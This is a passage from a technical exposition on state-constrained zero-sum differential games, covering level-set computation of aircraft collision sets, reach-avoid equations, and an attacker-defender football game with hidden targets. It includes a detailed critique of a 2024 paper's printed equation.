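The level-set method stores B at the points of a fixed grid and steps backwards from T. The edge of the set is wherever the stored function crosses zero, usually between grid points. At each point the program estimates the slope of B twice in every direction, using neighbours on the left for p⁻ and on the right for p⁺. The more accurate version uses three neighbours on each side and, near a kink, relies on the estimates that oscillate least. The program then replaces H with

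Ĥ = H(x, (p⁺ + p⁻)/2) + ½ Σ αᵢ(pᵢ⁺ − pᵢ⁻),

where αᵢ is the greatest rate at which H can change with pᵢ. The second term smooths the solution where the two slopes disagree. If it is too small the computation becomes unstable, and if it is too large it rounds off corners that should be sharp. Finally, in the simplest version of the time step,

B(t − Δt, x) = B(t, x) + Δt · min(0, Ĥ).

The time step Δt must shrink in proportion to the grid spacing. Otherwise, information could travel across more cells in one step than the slope estimates cover.

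Mitchell solved the collision game for x₁ from −6 to 20, x₂ from −10 to 10 and all relative headings. The set stops growing after about 2.6 units of time. To measure the error, he evaluated the computed function at 238,597 points on the exact edge, where it should be zero. These are the results of the high-order scheme, with errors in the same unit as the collision radius of 5:

| Intervals along x₁ | Grid points | Average error | Largest error | Largest error, in cells |
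|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 102,000 | 0.0129 | 0.450 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 787,800 | 0.0040 | 0.282 | 1.08 |
| 159 | 3,154,560 | 0.0019 | 0.206 | 1.27 |

The average error shrinks faster than the cells do, but the largest error shrinks more slowly. The largest error occurs at the sharp edge where the two halves of the barrier meet. A simpler scheme did much worse, with an average error of nearly one cell and a largest error of more than two cells.

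On the finest grid, with a radius of five miles, the largest error is about a fifth of a mile. The error can go in either direction, so the computed set may leave out some dangerous states even though the set is defined conservatively. A guarantee therefore requires an added margin, whose size is known here only because an exact solution exists.

The 2005 team also tested the method on air traffic. They computed sets in advance for a range of speeds and turn rates, and treated each pair of aircraft as two games, with each aircraft in turn as the evader. In about 1,600 examples from the control centre for northern California and Nevada, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. In one conflict, a controller ordered a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco to descend to keep it apart from a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles. The game doesn't allow descent,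 since both aircraft stay at one height. Three false alarms is few for a method that assumes a hostile pursuer. But nobody in these records was trying to collide, so the test is better evidence about needless alarms than about the worst case.

### Why the cost explodes

With n grid points along each of d axes, the program updates nᵈ values at every step. The number of steps also grows in proportion to n, so the total work grows like nᵈ⁺¹. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions therefore multiplies the work by sixteen. Each added dimension multiplies both the work and the memory by n. At 100 points per axis, the three-dimensional game has a million values and takes up 8 megabytes, while the same game in the six original coordinates has a trillion values and takes up 8 terabytes.

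Mitchell and colleagues give their running times only in general terms. In 2005, computations in up to three dimensions ran fast enough for interactive use, and those in four or five were slow but feasible on a machine with enough memory. Graphics processors have since made each update faster. *LevelSetPy* (2025), a software package that uses them, still describes the computation needed to update the grid as exponential in the dimension.

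Updating only the points near the edge of the set reduces the total work to about nᵈ. The program must then keep rebuilding the function around the edge, which took 25 to 50 per cent of the running time in Mitchell's version, and the function's values elsewhere are no longer useful.

Another option is to drop a coordinate and let Player 2 choose it. If Player 2 picks the relative heading, the collision game has two dimensions and its infeasible set contains every slice of the original one. This errs on the safe side, but an aircraft 17 miles ahead counts as a threat even if it is flying the same way as the evader, because Player 2 could have chosen a heading straight at the evader. If Player 1 picks the heading instead, the set shrinks to the collision disc and gives no warning.

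In *A Second-Order Reachable Sets Computation Scheme*, Molu, Abraham and Herbert (2022) compute reachable sets without a grid. They approximate the value by a quadratic function near a trial path, improve the path, and repeat from other starting states. They argue that the computation then grows only polynomially with the dimension. Their approximation assumes that the value is smooth near the path, but in the collision game the value has a kink where turning left and turning right are equally good. Mitchell warns that methods that search for individual optimal paths can miss some of them in this game, because several may start from the same state.

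### What other methods give outside the set

Computing B on the whole grid also gives each player's best turn. With p = ∇B, the evader's best turn is u = +1 if p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃ is positive and u = −1 if it is negative. The pursuer's best turn is v = −1 if p₃ is positive and v = +1 if it is negative. These rules apply on both sides of the edge, including at states that are safe now but could become infeasible after a wrong turn. Where B equals b, there may be nothing urgent to do, as when the aircraft are already separating.

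A closely related method computes the shortest time in which Player 2 can force a collision. Its equation has no time variable, but solving it takes repeated passes over the grid and saves little work. The computed time also tends to jump at the edge of the set. For aircraft flying straight at each other, it is about 2.5 just inside 17.8 and infinite just outside. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such a jump is hard to locate on a grid even to within one cell, whereas B passes smoothly enough through zero for the program to place the edge between grid points. Since the time is infinite at every safe state, Player 1 can't use it to work out which safe states are close to danger or which way to turn.

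Viability theory, the study of which states a system can remain in, works with sets directly. Its discriminating kernel is the maximal control-invariant set from the braking example, in which Player 1 can stay safe forever. The collision set stops growing after 2.6 units of time, so when at least that much time remains, the kernel and the infeasible set are complements, except possibly at their boundary. Terminology varies, and Xue and colleagues list "discriminating kernels", "backward reachable sets" and "stable bridges" as names for the same thing.

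Isaacs's barrier condition requires the min-max of the motion across the edge to be exactly zero, while the kernel needs only an inequality, which holds when Player 1 can always prevent outward motion. This weaker condition lets the theory handle state constraints and some dynamics that jump. Some programs based on the theory also guarantee that any error makes the answer too large or too small, as the user prefers, which the level-set programs of 2005 could not do. But they give only a yes or no for each cell, with no measure of how safe or unsafe the state is.

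### Reaching a target as well as avoiding one

Player 1 often has somewhere to go as well as something to avoid. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, consider aircraft that must pass through assigned windows on schedule while avoiding each other in the wind. Their equation uses both of the devices above. Player 1 may freeze the motion on reaching the target, and a bound on the value keeps a record of any earlier violation. If R is the value, with R ≤ 0 meaning success for Player 1, then

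max{ c(x) − R, ∂R/∂t + min(0, H) } = 0.

Here Player 1 minimises in H and Player 2 maximises.

Hirsch and colleagues treat five such tasks as one family and describe each with up to three functions. The function q is positive while the constraint holds, r is positive in the target, and ℓ is positive in a set where Player 1 may finish at time T. A positive value B means Player 1 can succeed. H is again the max-min from the collision game.

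| Player 1's task | Equation | Value at time T |
|---|---|---|
| Finish in the terminal set | ∂B/∂t + H = 0 | ℓ |
| Reach the target by time T | max{r − B, ∂B/∂t + H} = 0 | r |
| Keep the constraint until T | min{q − B, ∂B/∂t + H} = 0 | q |
| Keep the constraint and finish in the terminal set | min{q − B, ∂B/∂t + H} = 0 | min{q, ℓ} |
| Reach the target, keeping the constraint until then | min{q − B, max{r − B, ∂B/∂t + H}} = 0 | min{q, r} |

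The collision game is the third row with q = b, and the endpoint test that failed earlier is the first row with ℓ = b.

Their new task combines the last two rows. Player 1 succeeds by reaching the target or by finishing in the terminal set, and must satisfy the constraint until one of these happens. The equation is the same as in the last row, but the value at time T becomes min{q, max{r, ℓ}}. The other five tasks are special cases. For example, setting r to minus infinity and choosing an ℓ at least as large as q at time T gives the collision game.

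Solving the two halves separately and taking the better result for each state can miss states from which Player 1 wins the combined task. Hirsch and colleagues show this with a point on a line that moves according to x' = u + v, with u between 0 and 1 and v between −1 and 1. The point starts at −2 and has 4 units of time. Player 1 wins if it reaches the target, the interval from −1 to 1, or finishes in the terminal set, which is everything below 1. There is no other constraint. Player 2 can keep the point out of the target by pushing left throughout, or make it finish at 2 or beyond, outside the terminal set, by pushing right throughout. So Player 1 can't guarantee either goal alone. But a point that starts at −2 and finishes at 1 or beyond must cross the target on the way, so Player 2 can't prevent both, and Player 1 wins the combined task.

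## A football attacker who must not be caught: how an infinite payoff encodes the constraint

A football attacker runs for a target on the pitch while a defender tries to catch him. The attacker must avoid capture and also wants to finish close to the target. In *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combine both aims in a single payoff, which becomes infinite if the defender catches the attacker. In their full game, the attacker has two possible targets and the defender doesn't know which is the real one. For now, we assume both players know the target, which removes the defender's uncertainty but leaves the constraint unchanged.

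The attacker is Player 1 and the defender is Player 2. Each has a position and a velocity in two directions, which makes eight state variables in all, and each controls only their own acceleration. The pitch is a square with sides of 2 units, the game lasts one second, and the defender makes a catch by coming within 0.05 units. The constraint function is therefore

c(x) = 0.05 − (distance between the players),

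which is positive when the defender is close enough for a catch.

### Which states are feasible

In the 2024 definition, a state x is infeasible at time t if, for every strategy η of Player 1, Player 2 has a strategy ζ that makes the path leave C by time T. The feasible set Q(t) contains all other states. At time T, Player 2 has no time left to force the path out of C, so Ghimire and colleagues set Q(T) = C separately.

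This looks like the reverse of the definition in the collision game, where a single strategy of Player 2 had to beat every control of Player 1. But the strategies also differ, because each one here has a short delay, so a player's control at any moment can depend only on what the opponent did up to slightly earlier. The delay guarantees that any two strategies produce a definite pair of controls. Without it, one player in Berkovitz's game could adopt the rule "match" and the other "differ", and no pair of controls would satisfy both.

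With delays, the player who picks a strategy second has the advantage. Player 2 knows η and can work out what Player 1 will do over the next short interval before choosing a reply. Both definitions therefore favour Player 2, and both make the state 0 infeasible in Berkovitz's game with 1.2 units of time left. The order in which the players pick strategies doesn't matter in the football game or the collision game.

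Ghimire and colleagues also allow random strategies, and they count a state as infeasible if at least one possible outcome breaks the constraint. Randomising therefore can't make an infeasible state feasible, because a random strategy is safe only if every fixed strategy it might select is safe, and Player 1 could have used one of those instead.

We can work out parts of the football game's infeasible set by hand. The attacker can accelerate at up to 6 lengthways and 12 sideways, and the defender at up to 6 and 4, so the attacker can match any acceleration the defender chooses. If the players have the same velocity and are more than 0.05 apart, matching keeps the distance between them constant, so the state is feasible.

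A head-on run is more dangerous. Suppose the players approach each other lengthways at a combined speed of 2. The defender can cancel any lengthways braking, so the attacker has to dodge sideways, which gains at most 4s² units after s seconds. Gaining 0.05 units takes about 0.11 seconds. Given the round shape of the catching zone, the attacker must start about 0.234 units away. From any closer, the defender can force a catch.

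The feasible set depends on how the players move, the constraint and the time left, but not on the target or the payoff.

### Putting the constraint into the payoff

The construction uses a factor ρ that can take only two values. For a whole path,

ρ(path) = 1 if every state on the path is in C, and +∞ otherwise.

For a single state, ρ(x) is 1 if x is in C and +∞ if it is not. Ghimire and colleagues also define a state factor that looks ahead:

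ρ̄(t, x) = 1 if x is in Q(t), and +∞ otherwise.

The values ρ(x) and ρ̄(t, x) can differ. When the braking vehicle is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with 8 seconds left, ρ(x) is 1 because the vehicle has not yet passed the wall, but ρ̄(t, x) is infinite because Player 2 can force it through the wall.

The payoff of the constrained game is

g(x(T)) · ρ(path).

On a path that stays in C, the factor is 1 and Player 1 pays g as usual. If g is positive, the payoff on any other path is infinite, no matter how far outside C the path goes, how long it stays there, or whether it returns before the end.

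Player 2 wants the largest payoff, so from an infeasible state Player 2 ignores everything else and forces the violation, which makes the payoff infinite. Ghimire and colleagues describe the defender as switching to a pure chase at this point, while the attacker resigns. The attacker has no reason to do anything else, since the payoff is infinite whether the catch comes early or late. The value is defined for best play by both sides, so it does not account for a real attacker who might keep running in the hope that the defender will make a mistake.

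From a feasible state, Player 1 can guarantee a finite payoff, so Player 2 can only try to make it as large as possible. The threat of a violation still helps Player 2, because an attacker who has to run around the defender instead of straight at the target may finish farther from it, even if he is never caught.

An infinite payoff also rules out calculated risks. The expected payoff is infinite if a violation has any positive probability, so a strategy that fails once in a billion games is as bad for Player 1 as one that always fails.

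### Working backwards along a line of cells

Ghimire and colleagues compute the value by dividing the game into short steps of length τ and working backwards from the end. With a known target, their recursion is

V(T, x) = ρ(x) g(x),

V(t, x) = ρ(x) · min over u of max over v of V(t + τ, x + τ f(x, u, v)).

The second line is the one-step argument behind the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, with the factor ρ(x) in front. When the target is hidden, each step has one more operation to account for the defender's beliefs.

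A line of numbered cells, with cells 0 and below forbidden, is enough to show how this works. At each step Player 1 adds 0 or 1 to the cell number k, then Player 2 sees this move and adds 0 or −2. The payoff, before we multiply by ρ, is 1 + k in an allowed cell and 1 in a forbidden cell. Player 1 wants to finish in a low cell but must not enter a forbidden one.

Without the constraint, Player 1 has no reason to go up and Player 2 has no reason to push down, so U(k) = 1 + k in every allowed cell, however many steps remain.

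With the constraint added and one step left, V(1) = ∞, because whether Player 1 stays in cell 1 or moves to cell 2, a push of −2 leads to a forbidden cell (−1 or 0). From cell 2, Player 1 must move up to cell 3, because staying would allow a push into cell 0, while a push from cell 3 leads only to cell 1. Player 2 then does better by not pushing, and the game ends in cell 3 with a payoff of 4. So V(2) = 4, whereas U(2) = 3. From cell 3, Player 1 can safely stay, and V(3) = 4.

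With two steps left, we apply the same rule to these new values. From cell 2, a push leads to cell 0 if Player 1 stays and to cell 1 if he moves up. Cell 0 is forbidden, and cell 1 is allowed but now has an infinite value, so V(2) = ∞. From cell 3, Player 1 has to move up to cell 4, and V(3) = 5, compared with U(3) = 4. Applying the rule once more gives the last column.

| Cell | U | V at the end | V, 1 step left | V, 2 steps left | V, 3 steps left |
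|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | ∞ |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

We marked only cells 0 and below as forbidden. The recursion adds one more infeasible cell with each step, so with n steps left, cells 1 to n are infeasible. The maximum over v is infinite if any push leads to an infinite value, and the minimum over u is finite if some move by Player 1 rules out every such push. A direct count gives the same result, since Player 2 can gain at most one cell per step against a Player 1 who always moves up.

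In the lowest feasible cell, V is 1 higher than U. Player 1 moves first within each step, so he has to move away in case a push comes, and then it doesn't come. If Player 2 moved first, V(2) with one step left would be 3, the same as U(2). The difference is always one cell, so making the cells and steps a tenth as large would make it a tenth as large. In continuous time, V equals U on the feasible set, as it did for the braking vehicle.

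### What a finite step can get wrong

The recursion gives the exact value of a game played in steps and approximates the value of a game in continuous time, with an accuracy that depends on τ.

Checking the constraint only at the ends of time steps can miss violations. Ghimire and colleagues use steps of 0.1 seconds in the football game. Suppose the players are 0.1 apart and running straight at each other at a combined speed of 2. One step later they have swapped sides and are 0.1 apart again. Both states satisfy the constraint, but the defender ran through the attacker in between. The starting state is infeasible because 0.1 is less than 0.234. To avoid relying on these checks alone, Ghimire and colleagues first estimate Q(t) with a separate neural network, trained on a continuous-time equation, and then set V to infinity outside it.

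A finite step can also move the edge of the feasible set. In the recursion, the braking vehicle travels a whole step at its old speed before the brakes take effect. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a vehicle at 20 m/s needs 41 m to stop instead of 40, so at 40.5 m the computed value is infinite although the true value is finite. Shorter steps narrow this band but never remove it.

Ghimire and colleagues state that the computed values converge uniformly to V on every bounded, closed region as τ shrinks to zero. This can hold only on regions away from any edge where V jumps to infinity, because for each τ some state near the edge may have a finite computed value and an infinite V, or the reverse.

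### When the payoff is zero or negative

We gave the forbidden cells a payoff of 1 because using 1 + k everywhere would make the payoff zero in cell −1 and negative below that. Multiplying the payoff of −1 in cell −2 by infinity would then give −∞, the best possible result for Player 1. In cell −1, the result would be undefined because it would be zero times infinity.

Setting zero times infinity equal to zero, as probability theory often does, does not help here. Under that convention, Player 1 could stay in cell 1 with one step left. A push would land him in cell −1, where the violation would carry no penalty, so Player 2 would not push and V(1) would be 2. Cell 1 would no longer count as infeasible, although Player 2 can still force a violation from it.

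The boat in the channel has the same problem. Its payoff is −x(T), and it must stay at or below the weir at 0. Every position beyond the weir has a negative payoff, so the multiplication would give a payoff of −∞ to a boat that crossed the weir and finished on the far side, rewarding it for violating the constraint.

The football payoff would too. Apart from terms for effort, it is the attacker's squared distance from the target minus the defender's. If the attacker finishes 0.2 units away and the defender 0.6, the payoff is 0.04 − 0.36 = −0.32. It is negative whenever the attacker finishes closer, which is his aim. If the defender caught him on the way, the multiplication would turn −0.32 into −∞. If the players finished equally far from the target, the payoff after a catch would be zero times infinity.

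The listed assumptions of the 2024 theorem require payoffs to be bounded and to vary smoothly enough, but say nothing about their sign. The restriction appears only inside the proof. There Ghimire and colleagues cut a path into two pieces, and the factor for the whole path is the larger of the factors for the pieces, ρ₀ and ρ₁. They then take a payoff a inside the maximum:

a · max{ρ₀, ρ₁} = max{aρ₀, aρ₁}.

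The argument assumes at this point that the payoff a is at least zero, but it needs a to be above zero. If a = 0, the expression is undefined whenever a violation occurs. The argument can also fail for negative a. With a = −1, ρ₀ = 1 and ρ₁ = ∞, for example, the left side is −∞ and the right side is −1.

One of two possible repairs is to add a constant that makes the payoff positive, which works if the payoff has a known lower bound. On a square pitch with sides of 2, no squared distance exceeds 8, so the difference of squared distances is at least −8, and adding 9 makes it at least 1. If the payoff also includes effort, the defender's effort can lower it by at most another 3.4 with the paper's weights and limits, so adding 12.4 keeps it at least 1. The constant raises every safe outcome by the same amount, so it does not change what either player should do.

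The other repair replaces the multiplication with an addition. Let χ(path) be 0 if the path stays in C and +∞ if it leaves, and use the payoff

g(x(T)) + χ(path).

Adding infinity to any finite number, positive or negative, gives infinity, so this version needs no constant. In the recursion, the factor ρ(x) in front of the minimum becomes an added term χ(x).

Other formulations avoid the problem. *Hamilton-Jacobi Equations for Two Classes of State-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Lee and Tomlin, 2021) keeps the constraint separate from the payoff, and the value is infinite wherever Player 1 can't satisfy it. The program of Ghimire and colleagues similarly assigns infinity outside Q(t) instead of multiplying, so the sign error in their payoff formula need not affect their computed results.

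Their convergence proof also replaces infinity with a large finite number K, which is the fixed penalty from the boat game. Because K replaces the payoff rather than multiplying it, a negative payoff causes no trouble here either.

### Testing the printed equation

Besides the recursion, Ghimire and colleagues give a differential equation for the constrained value. With a known target it reads

min{ ρ(x)U(t, x) − w, ∂w/∂t + H(x, ∇w) } = 0,

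where w stands for the candidate value and H(x, p) is the min over u of the max over v of p · f(x, u, v), as in the unconstrained equation. They state that V is a viscosity subsolution, which means that it passes the half of the viscosity test in which a smooth function touches the candidate from above. The left-hand side must then be zero or more.

A minimum is nonnegative only if both of its entries are. The first entry contains no derivatives, so the test requires V ≤ ρ(x)U wherever a smooth function can touch V from above. Where V is continuous, the same inequality extends to the points in between. At a state in C, ρ(x) is 1, so V would have to be at most U.

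But V is never less than U, because adding a constraint on Player 1 can't lower the payoff he has to accept. If the equation were correct, the two inequalities would make V equal to U at every allowed state, so the constraint would have no effect until Player 1 had broken it.

The braking vehicle is a counterexample. From the 30 m start, U = 1 while V is infinite. No smooth function can touch an infinite value, so we replace infinity with K = 100, as the convergence proof does, before applying the test. All nearby states are infeasible too, so V is also 100 there, and the constant function 100 touches it from above. The first entry is then 1 − 100 = −99, and the test fails.

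Replacing ρ(x) with the state factor ρ̄(t, x), which is infinite at this state, gives the inequality V ≤ ρ̄U. This holds for the braking vehicle at infeasible states because the right side is infinite, and at feasible states because V and U are equal. That equality depends on a special feature of the braking game. In general, avoiding the forbidden region can worsen Player 1's payoff even when he is in no danger of entering it.

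For example, suppose a point moves in the plane at speed 1, with no opponent. It starts at (−2, 0) and has 4 seconds, and the payoff is 1 plus its final distance from (2, 0). It may touch the edge of the disc of radius 1 around the origin but must not enter it. Without this constraint, the point travels 4 units in a straight line through the disc and reaches (2, 0) exactly on time, so U = 1.

With the constraint, the shortest route follows a straight line that just touches the disc, goes along the edge, and leaves on another straight line. Each straight part has length √(2² − 1²) = √3, and the arc between them covers 60 degrees, or π/3. The whole route measures

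2√3 + π/3 ≈ 4.51.

After 4 seconds the point is on the last straight part with about 0.51 still to go, so it can achieve a payoff of 1.51. It can't do better. If it could finish closer than 0.51 to the target, it could continue in a straight line without meeting the disc, which is one unit from the target, and the whole route would be shorter than the shortest one. So V ≈ 1.51.

Every allowed state in this example is feasible because the point can always move away from the disc. So ρ(x) and ρ̄(t, x) are both 1 at the start, and both versions of the equation require V ≤ 1. The payoff is at least 1 everywhere, so the sign problem does not contribute to this failure.

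The printed equation is therefore wrong, and changing the factor does not fix it. A program that solved it exactly would return U at every allowed state and find no infeasible states in C. Ghimire and colleagues also use the subsolution claim in their proof that the upper and lower values of the constrained game agree, so that proof needs repair too. This doesn't show that the two values differ. For games with known payoffs, they cite a separate 2022 proof by Lee.

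### Where the minimum came from

The minimum is correct in another part of the same proof. To find the defender's strategy when the target is hidden, Ghimire and colleagues work with a second function, the conjugate of the value. With only one possible target, the conjugate is a number p̂ minus the value V. Since V is at least U, p̂ − V is at most p̂ − U, so the conjugate needs an upper bound. This becomes a lower bound on V because of the minus sign.

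Their inequality for V over a short time interval contains a maximum, and the minimum appears only in their differential equation. If that equation also used a maximum, its first entry would require V ≥ U. This is true but of little use, because it follows from the definitions and does not show how far apart V and U are. Lee and Tomlin's equation for a related finite value also uses a maximum, with the constraint function c replacing U as the lower bound.

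An upper bound like the printed one belongs to a different kind of problem, in which the controller may stop at any moment and incur a stopping cost φ(x). *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (2022) gives the equation for this case. The value can't exceed φ, since the controller can always stop at once. Read this way, the printed equation describes a game in which Player 1 may switch off the constraint at any allowed state and continue without it. The vehicle at 30 m would switch it off immediately and drive through the wall.

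The recursion does not have this error, because U does not appear in it. If we added the upper bound by capping each new value at ρU, then with one step left, V(1) would fall from infinity to 2 and V(2) from 4 to 3. Every allowed cell would end up with its unconstrained value, and the infeasible set would be gone.

### The equation that does hold

Take a state inside the feasible set, away from its edge. For a short enough time, no control of either player can take the system out of the set, so the constraint has no immediate effect. The one-step argument from the unconstrained game then applies without change, and wherever V is continuous it satisfies

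∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V) = 0.

V is infinite outside the feasible set, and at the final time it equals g on C. The constraint therefore affects V only through the boundary of the feasible set, and this effect spreads inwards as we solve the equation backwards.

The disc example confirms this. Just off the line through the two points, where one way around is shorter than the other, V is 1 plus the length of the shorter route minus the time left. If the point is held still, V rises at rate 1 as time passes. The best move shortens the route at rate 1, so H is −1 and the sum is zero. So the second entry of the printed equation is correct here, and the first entry, U − V ≈ −0.51, makes the equation fail.

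The convergence proof in the 2024 paper uses a version close to this one. It applies the ordinary equation where the value is below K and a bound of K where the value equals K, but it still leaves out what happens at the edge of C.

At that edge only half of the viscosity test applies. In the example of the boat with engine speed 2 and current speed 1, V = 0 near the weir when there is time to spare. The function φ = −x touches V from above at the weir, as seen from the allowed side. Substituting φ into the left-hand side gives −1, so V would fail the test even though it is the true value. The −1 comes from driving at full speed across the weir, which Player 1 is not allowed to do. The test from above must therefore exclude the edge.

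The test from below still works at the edge of C, and it rules out the unconstrained value U. Near the weir, U is −x − (T − t). The function φ = −(T − t) is flat in x and touches U from below at the weir on the allowed side. Applying the test with φ gives 1, but the result must be zero or less, so U fails. U satisfies the equation everywhere inside C and has the right final values, so without this condition at the edge it would count as a solution.

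A constrained viscosity solution, an idea due to Soner, is a function that passes the test from above in the interior and the test from below both in the interior and on the edge. *An algorithmic guide* includes a theorem for one-player problems. If the controller can move inwards from every point on the edge of C at a speed above some fixed minimum, then V is continuous on C and is the only constrained viscosity solution with the right final values. *State-constrained optimal control of the continuity equation and infinite-dimensional viscosity solutions* (2026) showed that the value satisfies the same two conditions when the state is a density instead of a list of numbers.

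The disc meets the inward-pointing condition, because a point on its edge can move directly away from the disc at speed 1. The braking vehicle doesn't meet it, because at the wall with a speed of 20 m/s it moves outwards whatever Player 1 does. When the condition holds, every allowed state is feasible, so a theorem that assumes the condition doesn't apply to games in which Q(t) is smaller than C. For those games we have to find Q(t) first or, as with the two connected ponds, add a variable that keeps the values finite.

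Ghimire and colleagues find Q(t) with the capped equation from the collision game, where an upper bound does belong. The equation's first entry is b(x) − B, where b is now the distance between the players minus 0.05.

The appendix that contains this equation uses the letter c for b, which reverses the sign of c relative to the main text, but still defines C as the states with c ≤ 0. Taken literally, this definition would allow the attacker only the positions in which the defender has already caught him. With the main text's c, the first entry should be −c(x) − B.

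## The football game with a hidden target: computing strategies inside the feasible set

Now suppose the pitch has an upper and a lower target, but only one counts. A chance event determines which one before the game. Both players know the odds, but only the attacker sees the result. This is a game with one-sided information, and the attacker's private knowledge is his type. According to *A probabilistic representation for the value of zero-sum differential games* (2016), Cardaliaguet introduced such games as a continuous-time version of the repeated games that Aumann and Maschler studied in the 1960s.

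The defender can learn about the target by watching the attacker move. Let p be the probability that the upper target is the real one, given everything both players have seen so far. The theory assumes that the defender knows the attacker's strategy for each target, so both players can update p by Bayes's rule and always agree on it.

The attacker may randomize his moves. If he chooses each move with the same probability whichever target is his, his moves reveal nothing about the target and p does not change. If he makes different moves for the two targets, his first move sends p to 0 or 1. He can also use the same moves with different probabilities for the two targets, which moves p only part of the way toward 0 or 1, and this is sometimes best.

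### Revealing part of the secret

Ghimire and colleagues work through a small example, a variant of the textbook beer-quiche game. Player 1 is tough with probability 1/3 and weak otherwise, and orders beer or quiche. Player 2 sees the order but not the type, and either bullies Player 1 or defers. With the signs changed so that Player 1 minimises, the payoffs are:

| Type and order | Player 2 bullies | Player 2 defers |
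|---|---|---|
| Tough, beer | −2 | −1 |
| Tough, quiche | −1 | 0 |
| Weak, beer | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, quiche | 1 | −2 |

If both types order quiche, Player 2 learns nothing and bullies, and the expected payoff is 1/3 · (−1) + 2/3 · 1 = 1/3. If both order beer, the expected payoff is 2/3. Full disclosure also gives 1/3, because the tough type orders beer and gets −1, while the weak type orders quiche and gets 1.

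Player 1 does better by partly revealing its type. The tough type always orders beer, and the weak type orders beer a quarter of the time. Half of all orders are then for quiche, which only the weak type orders, so the belief that Player 1 is tough falls to 0 and the payoff is 1. The other half are for beer, which raises the belief to 2/3. Bullying and deferring are then equally good for Player 2, and both give a payoff of −2/3, so the average payoff is 1/6.

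The general rule follows the same pattern. Suppose Player 1 wants to move the belief from p to p¹ with probability λ₁ and to p² with probability λ₂, where λ₁p¹ + λ₂p² = p. Write pᵢ for the probability of type i. Type i then chooses the move meant for pʲ with probability

λⱼ pʲᵢ / pᵢ.

For the weak type and quiche this is ½ · 1 / (2/3) = 3/4. On a graph of payoff against belief, splitting lets Player 1 replace any stretch of the curve with the straight line between its endpoints. The value therefore never rises above such a line, so it is convex in p. With two types, Player 1 never needs more than two moves at a time, because two points determine a line.

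*A BSDE approach to stochastic differential games with incomplete information* (2011) gives a quicker argument. Suppose chance first draws one of two beliefs and then draws the type from it. If both players learn the result of the first draw, the expected value is the average of the two values. If only Player 1 learns it, Player 1 should do at least as well. This step assumes that private information can't hurt the player who has it, which is true because Player 1 can always reveal it, as in the splitting strategy.

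### Hexner's game: when to stop hiding

Hexner solved a version of the football game without the catch in 1979. The attacker wants to finish closer to the real target than the defender, and effort adds to each player's loss. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) places the targets at (0, 1) and (0, −1). With these targets, each player only has to choose one number m, the height of the point they steer for. If the real target is at height θ, steering for m during a short time dt adds (m − θ)² d(t) dt to that player's loss.

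For these dynamics the rate d can be worked out by hand. With s seconds left, a weight of 1 on squared distance and a weight of r on squared sideways acceleration,

d = 9rs² / (3r + s³)².

The weight r is 0.025 for the attacker and 0.1 for the defender. At the start of a one-second game, the rate is 0.19 for the attacker and 0.53 for the defender. Acceleration is penalized more heavily for the defender, so the defender needs to start early, while the attacker can turn late. The two rates cross 0.47 seconds into the game, when s³ = 0.15. After that, further hiding hurts the attacker more than the defender.

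If the odds are even, both players steer for the midpoint until then. The attacker then turns towards his target and the defender follows. The next table compares this revelation time with others. It gives the change in payoff relative to a game in which the defender knows the target from the start, and lower is better for the attacker.

| Attacker reveals the target after | Change in payoff |
|---|---|
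| 0 s | 0 |
| 0.4 s | −0.163 |
| 0.47 s | −0.172 |
| 0.5 s | −0.170 |
| 0.6 s | −0.124 |
| never | +0.161 |

Ghimire and colleagues give the revelation time as about 0.4 seconds, and the group's later papers give 0.5 seconds for a version played in ten steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the attacker can't turn at 0.47 seconds, but turning at 0.4 or 0.5 is only slightly worse for him.

A convexity argument gives the same answer. At belief p, hiding for the rest of the game changes the payoff by 4p(1 − p) times the integral of the attacker's rate minus the defender's. The factor 4p(1 − p) is concave and equals zero at p = 0 and p = 1. After 0.47 seconds the integral is positive, so the straight line between these endpoints lies below the curve, and the attacker does better by splitting the belief to 0 or 1, which reveals the target. Before 0.47 seconds, the option to reveal later makes the payoff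 change convex in p, so splitting the belief doesn't help the attacker.

### One infeasible set for every belief

The feasible set Q(t) doesn't depend on the target, so it is the same for every belief p. From an infeasible state, the defender can force a catch without knowing where the attacker wants to go. At any given time and state, the value is therefore either infinite for all beliefs or finite for all of them.

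The expected payoff is now an average over targets as well as random moves, and any chance of a catch still makes it infinite. Suppose the lower target has probability 0.01, and the attacker's plan for it includes a bluff that ends in a catch one time in a hundred. A catch then happens in one game in ten thousand, so a finite penalty of 100 would add only 0.01 to the expected payoff, but an infinite penalty rules the bluff out. The attacker may still choose at random, but only among moves that keep him feasible.

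For the same reason, we can compute the infeasible set without considering random strategies. Randomising can't make an infeasible state feasible for the attacker, as we saw in the game with a known target. It doesn't help the defender either, since any random strategy that sometimes makes the catch must include a fixed strategy that does. The capped equation from the collision game therefore applies unchanged and doesn't involve the belief.

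This would fail if the secret were about the attacker's abilities. In the head-on run at a combined speed of 2, an attacker who can accelerate sideways at 12 needs 0.234 units of room, while one who can manage only 6 needs about 0.45. At a distance of 0.3 the first attacker is safe and the second is not, so the expected payoff is infinite if the defender gives the weaker type any positive probability. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, study a secret of this kind without a state constraint. In their solution, the stronger and weaker types move identically until a revelation time determined by the players' equilibrium, then play openly. *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026) considers attackers with hidden speeds and describes the methods for games with incomplete information as still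 immature.

### The recursion with a belief

Leaving aside the proof that this game has a value, the recursion for the known target needs one more operation:

V(T, x, p) = ρ(x) · [p g₁(x) + (1 − p) g₂(x)],

V(t, x, p) = ρ(x) · Vex( min over u of max over v of V(t + τ, x + τ f(x, u, v), p) ).

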